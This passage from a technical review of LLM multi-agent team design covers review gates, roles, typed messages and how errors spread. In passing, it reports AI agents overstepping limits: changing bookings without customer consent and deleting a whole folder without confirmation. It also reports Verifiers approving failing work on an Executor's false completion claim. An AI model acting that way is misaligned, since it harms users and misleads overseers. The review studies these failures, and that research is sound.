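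A strict protocol doesn't have to be fixed before the run, which weakens one objection to rigid designs. ZipperGen also lets a model write the workflow for a new task, then checks the workflow and derives the local programs from it. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to divide a calculation among three calculator agents. If the calculation involved division by zero, the whole expression was supposed to evaluate to 0.

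The three weakest models produced no acceptable workflow, even with eight attempts per run. The other three produced 28 acceptable workflows. All 28 ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer. The six wrong ones set only the impossible division to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 wrote an acceptable workflow on its first attempt in all 10 runs, but 4 of its answers were wrong. The checks ensured that the agents could complete their exchange, but not that the model had understood the task.

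### Work lost to strict formats

When a team cannot repair a badly formatted message, the whole run may fail. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents to recruit, in a specific format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, an older 14-billion-parameter model, format errors accounted for 57.44% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 52.89% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The figure for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was about 22%, although the published percentages for that test add up to 102%.

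These are shares of failures, not of all runs, and they depend heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse did much worse than other methods with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen but not with the larger ones. Newer models can still have trouble with strict formats. In the typed version of the team that Yang and colleagues tested, 8% to 17% of runs never finished.

A program that reads answers too strictly can also reject correct ones. With Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model judged its answers and 25.6% under one set of fixed text-matching rules. When Huang and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human judgements, the model-based methods agreed with people more than 98% of the time, and the best rule-based method did so only 65% of the time. Most of the answers rejected only by the rules were therefore probably correct but in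 an unexpected form.

### When a gate is worth having

Whether a gate improves results depends on how many errors it repairs and how much good work it rejects. Suppose one stage of a job produces an error with probability e. A gate repairs a share c of the errors and wrongly discards a share f of the correct outputs. Without the gate, the probability of a correct result is 1 − e. With it, the probability is

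(1 − e)(1 − f) + ce

The gate helps only if

f(1 − e) < ce

This is premise A3 applied to a single gate, which must remove more failures than it adds. If e = 0.05 and c = 0.8, then 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and the gate repairs 40 of them. It must therefore discard fewer than 40 of the 950 correct outputs, so the limit for f is 4.2%. If a better model lowers e to 0.01, the gate repairs only 8 errors, and the limit for f falls to 8 of 990 correct outputs, or 0.8%.

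A gate that discards 2% of correct outputs would therefore help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. The effect grows when a job has several stages. If ten stages each have this gate and fail independently, the weaker model's chance of completing them all correctly rises from 60% to 75%, while the stronger model's falls from 90% to 80%.

Designers should therefore retest their gates when they switch to a better model. Some false alarms will become rarer because the new model follows formats more reliably, but those caused by mistakes in the rules will remain.

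Elina's tests of Maat show how common such mistakes can be. The checker halted 94 of 174 simulated jobs, which included processing insurance claims and assessing hospital patients. Many of the jobs contained planted errors. By Elina's count, 58 halts stopped a real error, one was a justified request for help and 35 were false alarms, all caused by faults in the checker. For example, it treated a patient's empty allergy list as missing work, and it rejected correct decisions to deny a claim because it required a payout.

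Elina first reported that the checker improved the results in all six kinds of job. An audit found that the scoring programs for three of them had given full marks for any early halt, including false alarms. When Elina counted unjustified halts as failed work, jobs with the checker scored lower than those without it in four of the six kinds. Elina has since fixed the faults but has not reported new live runs. False alarms ended 20% of the checked jobs, but this is not an estimate of f for a single gate, because each job had several handoffs.

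The formula leaves out retries. If an agent can resend a rejected message, f should include only correct work that is permanently lost. Seven of the nine models in Verma's study finished every run, even though the checker rejected between 3.5% and 21.4% of their attempts. For those seven, the gate added time and model calls.

Like the earlier calculation for brittle teams, the formula treats all failures as equally bad. If letting a wrong output through is L times as bad as discarding a correct one, the condition becomes f(1 − e) < Lce. With the better model and L = 10, the gate can discard up to 8.1% of correct outputs and still be worthwhile.

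Finally, e can vary greatly with circumstances. In Sikaroudi's tests, the standard Haiku agent changed a booking without consent in 23% of runs with impatient customers but in none with cooperative ones. A designer who measured e only with cooperative customers could conclude from the formula that the gate was useless.

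## What happens when roles are removed or enforced

Most comparisons of agent teams change several things at once, such as the roles, the number of agents and the amount of work. An experiment published by Yang and colleagues in November 2026 comes closer to isolating roles. In every version, three agents running on the same model take turns in the same order, with the same budget of model calls and the same evaluator. The researchers changed the roles and recorded what else had to change with them.

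### The procedure

As in the earlier counting example, each team had six cycles per problem, and an answer reached the evaluator only if the Reviewer approved it. If a team had not submitted an answer when the cycles ran out, its last answer was graded.

The three main versions of the team were:

The agents ran on gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.3-70B, open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. The gemma and gpt-oss agents attempted 1,600 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 574 college science problems from SciBench. The Llama agents attempted only 400 Omni-MATH problems. Yang and colleagues excluded multiple-choice tests because, on a question with four options, a team that abandons a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

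Two measures separate getting an answer from repairing it. *First-pass accuracy*, A, is the share of runs whose first graded answer is right. The *recovery rate*, R, is the share of the other runs that still end with a right answer. A pass ends the run, so a team cannot lose a correct first answer, and final accuracy is

F = A + (1 − A) · R

### Better division of labour, but no better first answers

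The role prompts divided the work. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with role prompts and in at least 85% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, which seldom answered when it had a role prompt but answered in about 90% or more of first cycles when it didn't. The Executor nearly always answered in both versions, and the Reviewer often did too, so the division depended largely on instructing the Planner not to answer.

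Part of this difference comes from the design, because the prompt without roles asks every agent for its best current answer. But the agents also repeated more of each other's work. Without roles, the gemma and Llama Planners wrote out full solutions, and the Executors recalculated many of the same numbers.

This supports premise A2, that roles remove overlap, even when the roles exist only in prompts. But the overlap did no harm here. On Omni-MATH, gemma's first answers were right 80.2% of the time in both versions. Llama scored 30.8% with roles and 31.6% without them, and gpt-oss scored 71.3% with roles and 76.3% without. One model played all three agents, so the Planner brought no new ability to the team whether or not it solved the problem itself. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gpt-oss did better without roles because its answers vary between attempts, which would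 make extra attempts useful.

### Recovery after a wrong first answer

The two teams differed much more in how often they repaired a wrong answer. With gemma on Omni-MATH, the team with roles recovered in 22.2% of the runs that began with a wrong answer, and the team without roles in 60.9%. With A = 0.802, the formula gives a final accuracy of 0.846 with roles and about 0.92 without them. On 236 problems, both teams' first answers were wrong. Only the team without roles recovered on 89 of these, and only the team with roles recovered on 4.

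The team without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and test. Llama's recovery rate on Omni-MATH was 1.4% with roles and 14.7% without. The relative advantage was smaller for gemma on SciBench, where it recovered 25.4% of the time with roles and 41.9% without. When the researchers repeated gemma's no-roles run, the difference on problems that both teams had first got wrong fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052, compared with 0.013 the first time).

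The evaluator could see the solution when it wrote its hints, so it might have given answers away despite instructions not to. Yang and colleagues found the exact answer in at most 2.3% of failing verdicts for any combination. Excluding the gemma runs in which a hint contained the exact answer barely changed the recovery rates on Omni-MATH (21.2% and 59.9%). Hints may still have revealed part of a solution, but the researchers did not check for this.

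Removing the feedback along with the role prompts would have reversed the result. With neither roles nor feedback, gemma recovered only 5.1% of the time, and in 84.5% of its failed runs the team gave the same answer throughout.

### The Reviewer's control over feedback

The table covers runs in which the first answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference in recovery to the Reviewer's right to withhold an answer from the evaluator, because a team that submits less often gets fewer hints.

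| Model and test | Submissions per run, with roles / without | Approval in later cycles where allowed, with roles / without | Runs with roles that never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 / 3.20 | 25% / 96% | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 / 3.53 | 53% / 68% | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 / 2.71 | 1% / 82% | 205 of 276 |
| gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 / 3.62 | 35% / 99% | 3 of 118 |
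| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 / 3.95 | 67% / 78% | 1 of 124 |

The Reviewer's prompt included a rule against approving an answer in a cycle that followed a fail, but this rule accounts for only 19% of the times gemma's Reviewer withheld approval on Omni-MATH. Over half of these cases came before the team had submitted anything. The SciBench Reviewers were less strict, which fits the smaller difference in recovery there.

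To test the explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts unchanged but had the software submit the team's current answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this once, with gemma on 400 Omni-MATH problems. The recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, compared with 54.9% for the team without roles on the same problems. Of the 70 problems that both the modified team and the team without roles first got wrong, each recovered 7 that the other did not.

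This comes close to directly testing premise B2, that fixed roles take away the information or authority needed for repair. Removing only the Reviewer's veto, while keeping the agents' roles, restored most of the missing recoveries. First answers were about as accurate as before (76.8% correct, compared with 77.3%), so the extra discussion before a first submission had not improved them.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the teams used each verdict equally well. They cut off each run without roles after as many verdicts as the team with roles had received on the same problem. Across 998 problems that both teams first got wrong, recovery was then 0.9 percentage points higher with roles (95% interval −1.4 to 3.3). This interval makes the comparison look more precise than it is, because in 507 pairs the team with roles had received only one verdict, so neither team could recover. On the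 other 491 problems, the difference was 1.8 points (interval −2.9 to 6.5).

A scoring problem also affects this comparison. The program graded the last answer a team submitted, but some teams later found the right answer and never sent it to the evaluator. If those runs count as recoveries, the team with roles has a statistically significant lead of 2.9 points. Roles may therefore have helped the team use feedback slightly better, while the Reviewer's veto meant it received little feedback.

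Under the same cap on model calls, a single gemma agent solved 86.9% of the Omni-MATH problems, while the team with roles solved 84.6%. The single agent also consulted the evaluator more often, 1.66 times per problem compared with 1.11 for the team. The single-agent runs come from an earlier data collection. With gpt-oss, the single agent and the team did about equally well.

### Why Reviewers withhold approval

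The counts in the table come from runs whose first answer was wrong, so the Reviewer was often right to object. But an objection helps only if the team can find the mistake. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found that 86.1% of the Reviewer's warnings in such a team pointed to a real error. But when its criticism was correct and useful, the team's next answer changed only 33.6% of the time. Submitting the wrong answer would at least have given the team a hint from a model that knew the solution.

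Reviewers also reject good work. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to judge 228 pieces of hardware design code, half of them faulty, without running the code. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty pieces, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. gpt-oss-120b rejected 14.9% of the correct pieces, gemma-4-31B 38.6% and Llama-3.3-70B 41.2%. These three models ranked in the same order, from most to least permissive, as Reviewers on Omni-MATH. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the match suggests that part of the strictness comes from the model rather than the role.

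If so, better models may make this problem smaller. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct code in Mahmud's test. The order of the Reviewer's output matters too. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the code and write its reasons before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often. Telling it to reason did not help if the verdict still came first.

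A Reviewer that shares a model with the Executor may be a poor choice. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, then rejected 18 of those correct solutions when reviewing its own work. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one. Revision after gpt-oss-20b's reviews raised the number of correct answers to 64, compared with 58 after self-review, a difference that could be due to chance. Tanveer also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as approvals, which makes it look somewhat better in the comparison. Still, Yang and colleagues' Reviewers might have submitted more often if they had used a different model from the agents they reviewed.

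Some Reviewers are too lenient. In the software tasks in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic check and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete. In a separate comparison with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Designers therefore have to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, because calling an agent a Reviewer doesn't determine which will be more common.

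### Roles enforced by typed messages

Enforcing the roles made the Reviewers submit more often. In runs with a wrong first answer, the average number of submissions rose from 1.27 to 2.02 for gemma and from 0.32 to 1.84 for Llama. Recovery rose for all three models on Omni-MATH, but only Llama's increase, from 1.4% to 13.9%, was statistically significant.

Final accuracy did not improve, because many runs ended when an agent used up its retries for a malformed message. In the other versions of the team, at most 2.5% of runs ended without a graded answer.

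| Model | Runs that never finished | Change in accuracy, counting them as wrong | Change in accuracy, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 8.0% | −2.25 points | +1.90 points |
| gpt-oss | 9.9% | −0.50 points | +3.61 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 17.0% | +1.75 points | +4.53 points |

With unfinished runs counted as wrong, the only significant change from the team with role prompts is a loss for gemma. Excluding those runs would have produced a significant gain for every model. For premise A3, the enforced interface removed some failures through better recovery but added about as many new ones, or more.

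The false gain would also have seemed to confirm the finding in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) that structured specifications help weaker models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, built 33% of the required parts of a web interface from a prose description and 100% from typed contracts. Similarly, Llama was the weakest model in the last column of the table and gained most. But Canedo varied the specification given to a single coding agent, not the messages between agents, so that finding can hold even though the gain here was false.

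Some of the lost runs had little to do with roles. When Yang and colleagues restored the Executor's access to the shared discussion on 400 problems, gemma's final accuracy rose by 4.5 points, mainly because more runs finished. The change did not help gpt-oss.

Length limits also caused messages to be rejected. The researchers abandoned an early version of the experiment after 121 runs because 74% of the rejected messages had been cut off at the model's length limit. They doubled the limit for the main experiment. A strict interface makes a team more brittle because it has to reject a message that is missing its last line, which a team exchanging ordinary text could often still use.

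Kim and colleagues compared stated roles with enforced ones on 25 software tasks, enforcing them through separate permissions rather than typed messages. The share of tasks passed did not differ significantly. Under enforcement, Verifiers' attempts to edit the Executor's code fell from 256 to 72, but cases of the Executor doing the planning rose from 261 to 416. Enforcement can thus reduce one kind of overstepping while another becomes more common. Here, the Executor may have planned more because it no longer saw the full requirements and had to work out more itself.

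### When a strict Reviewer is the better choice

Yang and colleagues' experiment favours teams that submit often, because the evaluator has the correct answer, teams can consult it freely, and a wrong submission does no damage. A run also ends once a submission passes, so the experiment can't show how often a team without roles would have gone on to spoil a correct answer. A fair test of premise B1 has to count those cases. The main comparison is exploratory, because the researchers added the version with feedback but no roles after finalising their original dataset, although they wrote down its main analysis before collecting the results. All the tasks were text problems with definite answers, which are very different from the work of an agent that edits files or deals with customers.

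Over 400 problems, the forced-submission run solved 37 more than the team with a veto and used about 260 more verdicts, or about seven for each additional problem solved. Those extra verdicts are easy to justify if each comes from an automated test that takes a few seconds, but they may not be worthwhile if each requires a laboratory experiment or an hour of a specialist's time.

A wrong submission can also do harm. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and a right submission is worth 1. A wrong one does harm H but brings feedback worth V. Submitting is better than doing nothing if

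p + (1 − p)(V − H) > 0, or equivalently H < V + p / (1 − p)

In the experiment H is zero, so submitting always passes this test. If p is 0.8, submitting passes only if a wrong submission does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good, plus whatever the feedback is worth. The harm from a mistaken bank transfer could easily exceed that limit. The Reviewer can also ask for another check instead of doing nothing, which strengthens the case for waiting.

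Permanently deleting files should require approval beforehand, because a later review cannot bring them back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation.

Feedback also helps little if nothing reveals the mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied edits that use line numbers to identify the code to replace. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong text without an error message. A stricter program that looked for the surrounding text, and rejected the edit if the match was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. A similar check on shell commands caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also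 flagged 7% to 10% of the valid ones, depending on how it treated ambiguous cases.

Long computing times can justify a strict gate even when the work is reversible. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose critics review scripts before it submits simulation jobs, some of which take hours of computing time. In a heat-conduction task, the critics raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. The most common mistake was leaving out an option, which let the simulation finish and return a plausible but wrong value. The critics ran on GPT-5 and reviewed an agent running on the smaller GPT-5-mini, an advantage that Yang and colleagues' Reviewers lacked.

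A designer can limit how long a gate holds up the work. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a checker for actions such as bookings and cancellations. An agent can revise a flagged action twice, after which its next proposal goes ahead unchecked. On airline tasks, where this was the only check, four of six models became more reliable and two became less reliable. On telephone-support tasks, results improved for all eight models, but there the checker also stopped agents from giving up too early, which may explain most of the gain. The limit on revisions prevents the endless withholding seen in the mathematics teams, but it also lets an irreversible action go ahead unchecked after the agent has repeatedly failed the check. Referring such cases to a person would be safer.

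## How errors spread through pipelines, hierarchies and flat teams

A Reviewer or a typed interface can stop some errors, and the harm done by those that get past depends partly on which agents read them next. Studies of how well chains, hierarchies and flat teams cope with faults seem to contradict each other. One large study found that hierarchies cope best, while another found them almost as fragile as a team can be.

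### How an error travels

An error usually reaches the final answer in four steps. One agent makes the error and sends it to another agent, which accepts it and builds on it. In the counting problem, the Executor skips a step and produces 658. If the Reviewer accepts that number and a fourth agent turns it into a percentage, the percentage will be wrong even if the fourth agent calculates correctly.

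The receiving agent does not have to accept the error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out that it may also reject or revise what it receives. They measured these responses by running each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and comparing every agent's input and output across the two runs. With only one kind of error, their model simplifies to

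x_out = m · x_in

Here x_in is the difference between an agent's inputs in the two runs, x_out is the difference between its outputs, and m is how strongly the agent passes the error on. Along a chain, the values of m multiply, so three agents with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 would pass on 36% of the original error. If the error can reach the last agent by several routes, the amounts arriving by each route add up, so an extra link between agents can also spread an error further.

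Yu and colleagues estimated these factors in six kinds of workflow and used them to predict the conditions under which errors would do the most damage. The predicted order had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed one, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the final effect directly, without modeling the individual agents, reached 0.47. In their model, the spread depends on the topology, where the error enters and which agent's output counts as the answer, so two chains with identical links can respond very differently to the same mistake.

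*From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a single planted error through several systems. It distinguishes errors that start with the first agent in a chain, the coordinator of a star, or an ordinary worker. In a strict chain, information only flows forward, so the agent that made the mistake never sees what the others did with it.

### The arithmetic of chains and second paths

Suppose a job passes through four agents, each of which does its own part correctly 95% of the time. If no agent repairs an earlier error, the chance of a correct result is

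0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

The team fails 19% of the time, nearly four times as often as any one of its agents. If each later agent fixed half of the errors it received and never spoiled correct work, the team would fail about 9% of the time.

A second source of evidence can also help. Suppose an agent can get the evidence it needs by either of two paths, and each path fails with probability q. If the failures are independent, both paths fail with probability q². With q = 0.1, the agent is left without the evidence 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single path. If a single fault disables both paths, the probability stays at 10%.

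Most cases fall in between. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, works out the chance that an agent makes an error and a checker misses it, and the same formula applies to two paths:

P(both fail) = q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability is 5.5%, so more than half of the original risk remains. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Agents that run on one model probably share even more weaknesses.

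The formula also assumes that the receiving agent can tell which path has failed, which is easy when a message doesn't arrive but harder when one message gives the answer as 658 and another as 686.

### Teams with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an early study, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted one faulty agent in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role prompt so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

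On average, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. The ranking was the same with both models and both kinds of fault. However, the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2%.

The six systems differed in more than topology. In one hierarchy, two agents debated the same question and a third judged between them, so when one debater was faulty, the judge still had the other's answer. In the two chains (MetaGPT and a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester), the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a second version. One of the two flat systems had only two agents, so one faulty agent was half the team.

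Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' success to a senior agent that sees several agents' answers to the same subtask. If so, the protection comes more from the duplicate work than from the chain of command, and a hierarchy in which every worker has a different job would lack it. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchies, because both attempted all four kinds of task, while one chain and one flat system attempted only coding, where faulty agents did the most harm.

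The faulty agent's position in the team also mattered. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on coding with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty Product Manager, whose mistakes affected everything that followed. Some planted errors improved the results. In one coding task, an agent noticed an obviously wrong line and asked for a correction, and the new version also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. But a comment claiming a bug had already been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept faulty code.

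Huang and colleagues tested repairs that bear directly on whether fixed roles cause brittleness. Their team of an analyst, a coder and a tester scored 76.2 on coding, but only 43.3 after the researchers planted a fault by rewriting the coder's prompt. Adding a passage to each agent's role prompt that allowed it to challenge the others' work raised the score to 70.7, recovering 83% of the loss. When they also added an inspector that read and corrected every message, the score rose to 75.0.

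This supports premise B1, that agents outside a role can help repair errors made within it. It also supports B2, because the agents had apparently been able to spot the problems but had kept to their assigned tasks. The team remained a chain and kept its roles, so the designer could get most of the repairs without giving up role separation. When no fault was planted, permission to object lowered the score only slightly, from 76.2 to 74.6. However, these models are now very old, and newer agents may object without being invited to.

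### What "17 times more errors" means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Google and MIT, studied the mistakes that models make on their own. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and average reasoning budget. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of design, model and test suite.

In the *independent* design, several agents work alone and a final step combines their answers. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their results. In the *decentralised* design, the agents debate one another. The *hybrid* design combines an orchestrator with some messages between peers. The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

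| Design | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is an amplification factor, which measures how failures compound while the agents work, with the single agent set at 1. Kim and colleagues estimate it by analysing the tokens in the run logs. They treat the ratio of error rates on tasks as a separate measure. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so that ratio could not exceed 1.9 even if a team failed every task.

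The differences in their count of factual errors are also much smaller. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the teams that communicated made 22.7% fewer on average. These figures can all be right, because errors in the logs may not reach the final answer. For example, three agents might repeat a false claim many times before an orchestrator rejects it.

Independent agents exchange no messages, so the 17.2 figure doesn't measure errors spreading from one agent to another. Their errors go straight into the combined answer because no agent checks them first.

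The comparison between 17.2 and 4.4 is some evidence for central checking, but little evidence of how much checking improves results. Amplification did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). The centralised design also had a slightly lower success rate than the decentralised one, despite its lower amplification. Central checking did reduce one common problem, which was agents failing to use information from earlier in the task. This happened at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator and 24.1% when agents worked independently.

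More communication did not always help. In the hybrid design, 12.4% of errors came from coordination failures such as misread messages, compared with 1.8% in the centralised design. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the protocol's complexity.

### Lost and damaged messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. They dropped or delayed some messages and gave others missing parts, altered content or out-of-date information. The study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair.

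All three designs had fixed roles. In the chain, a Planner sends a request to a Worker, the Worker sends its evidence to a Verifier, and the Verifier reports to a Decision agent. In the hierarchy, a Supervisor gives the task to a single Worker, then checks the evidence and decides. The design Zhou and colleagues call Flat is the same chain, except that the Worker's evidence also goes directly to the Decision agent. This is quite different from a team of equals in which any agent can reach the others.

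With faults, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often faults turned a success into a failure. This happened in 96.5% to 97.2% of the cases that the chain and the hierarchy had completed without a fault, and in 36.8% to 61.6% of those that Flat had, depending on the model. The chain and the hierarchy were therefore very brittle by the definition used earlier.

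Flat's advantage came almost entirely from faults at the last handoff, when the Worker sends its evidence on. If that message never arrived, Flat's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others'. If the message arrived with wrong content, the advantage was about 42 points. If the fault was in the original request or the result of a tool call, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In those cases, the evidence was already missing or wrong before the extra link was used.

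The 53.0% partly reflects where the faults occurred. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault struck the last handoff, where Flat had its spare link. If most faults had struck earlier, the three designs would have looked nearly the same.

A team can also recover by getting the evidence again. In the website administration tasks, agents browse in a loop, so they often get another chance to read a page. When the result of a tool call went missing, the chain and the hierarchy still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 of these runs, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The missing table reached the agents later in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. It never reached them in the other 28, which all failed. Neither design recovered after the last handoff, when the agents made no more tool calls.

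### Why the rankings differ

The studies tested different faults. In each study, the design that performed best had a second source of evidence that the fault did not affect.

| Study | Fault | Design that did best | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An agent makes mistakes | Hierarchy | Another agent's answer to the same question |
| Kim and colleagues | The models' own errors | Centralised, measured by amplification | An orchestrator that compares results |
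| Zhou and colleagues | A message is lost or damaged | Chain with an extra link | A direct copy of the evidence |

"Hierarchy" covers two very different arrangements here. The judge in the debate receives two answers to one question, while the Supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' study receives one message from its only Worker. The Supervisor unsurprisingly fails when that message is lost.

A second source may protect against some faults but not others. Flat's extra link protects against a lost message, but if the Worker is wrong, both links deliver the same wrong evidence. A second Worker would help in both cases, though it takes about twice as much work. Even two Workers offer little protection if both start from the same false document. Yu and colleagues call this *common exposure*, as opposed to *localised exposure*, in which the error reaches only one agent directly.

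Zhou and colleagues tested this limit in a small experiment with 18 runs per condition. They altered the evidence in the last handoff and gave the team a checker that could reject bad evidence and request it again. The checker raised the chain's successes from 0 to 18. When the same fault also damaged the replacement evidence, the chain fell back to 0, while Flat still succeeded every time because its direct link was intact. When the fault also reached that link, Flat scored 0.

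A second source also doesn't help if no agent acts on it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that shared all its messages while building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked that the tool support interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the tests passed the next review.

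Liu and colleagues also sorted 851 of the MAST traces by topology and found that the mix of failures differed. Layered pipelines, which resemble chains, had more cases of withheld or ignored information. Verification failures were more typical of systems with a central agent. Agents that shared a pool of messages more often drifted from the task or acted against their own reasoning. Each topology is represented by only a few systems, so prompts or other features may explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in 408 runs built with a single toolkit, so differences between toolkits are a less likely explanation.

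These results weaken a simple version of B2. Fixed roles can leave an agent with only one source of information, but the designer can add another without letting the agents choose their own roles. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one extra link made a chain with fixed roles far less brittle. None of the three studies compared fixed roles with freely chosen ones, so they can't show whether a team that chose its own roles would have found a second source by itself.

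### Faults that give no warning

A message with a missing part is much more dangerous than a missing message, which is usually easy to notice, because the agents can carry on as if nothing had happened. Of the 8,335 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had full records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing, 26.3% when its content was wrong, and zero when the last handoff never arrived or missed its deadline.

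In one task on a discussion site, the Worker's message to the Verifier lost three required pieces of evidence but was still readable, and the Verifier accepted it. The final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the scoring also required evidence for the answer. Some of the failures in this study may therefore be less serious than they sound.

Flat's extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the chain and 16.6% in Flat. Because Flat failed less often overall, silent failures made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% of the chain's. If the main danger is a wrong result that nobody questions, the two designs were almost equally risky, although the success rates alone would make Flat look much safer.

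Typed interfaces can help here, since a schema that required the three missing pieces of evidence would have rejected the Worker's message. In separate tests, Zhou and colleagues added a check that looked for missing or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence with the wrong identity. The check did little for messages that never arrived or arrived twice, which called for resending the message and ignoring duplicates. Of 106 failures, resending and removing duplicates repaired 67.9% and the evidence check repaired the rest; no failure was repaired by both.

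The check also found problems that were not visible in the results. In one test, Flat completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence before the direct link supplied the right evidence in time. A team like this can look reliable but could still fail if its direct link also fails.

### A better topology or a better model

Using a better model is another possible remedy for these failures. Zhou and colleagues compared it with changing the topology on 1,408 faulty cases that they had run with every combination of model and topology. Switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching the model. The two changes mostly rescued different runs.

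This makes sense because even a capable Decision agent can't use evidence that never reached it, and these agents had no way to look for it again. The comparison covered DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. It did not include the strongest models available, which might be more likely to notice that evidence was incomplete and refuse to answer. Even among these three, the choice of model mattered more in Flat, where the agents had evidence to work with.

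External evidence can also improve accuracy with few extra tokens if it goes to the right agent. Yu and colleagues used their estimates to find the agent that most needed help, then added retrieved documents to its input. Accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on average than with no retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens.

### When a team beats a single agent

Errors can enter at every handoff between agents, a risk that a single agent avoids. Whether a team is worth that risk depends heavily on the task. The table gives the results of Kim and colleagues' teams as the percentage change from a single agent's result, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

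| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely separate. One can read news about regulation while another searches company filings and a third looks at a firm's operations. An orchestrator then combines the findings.

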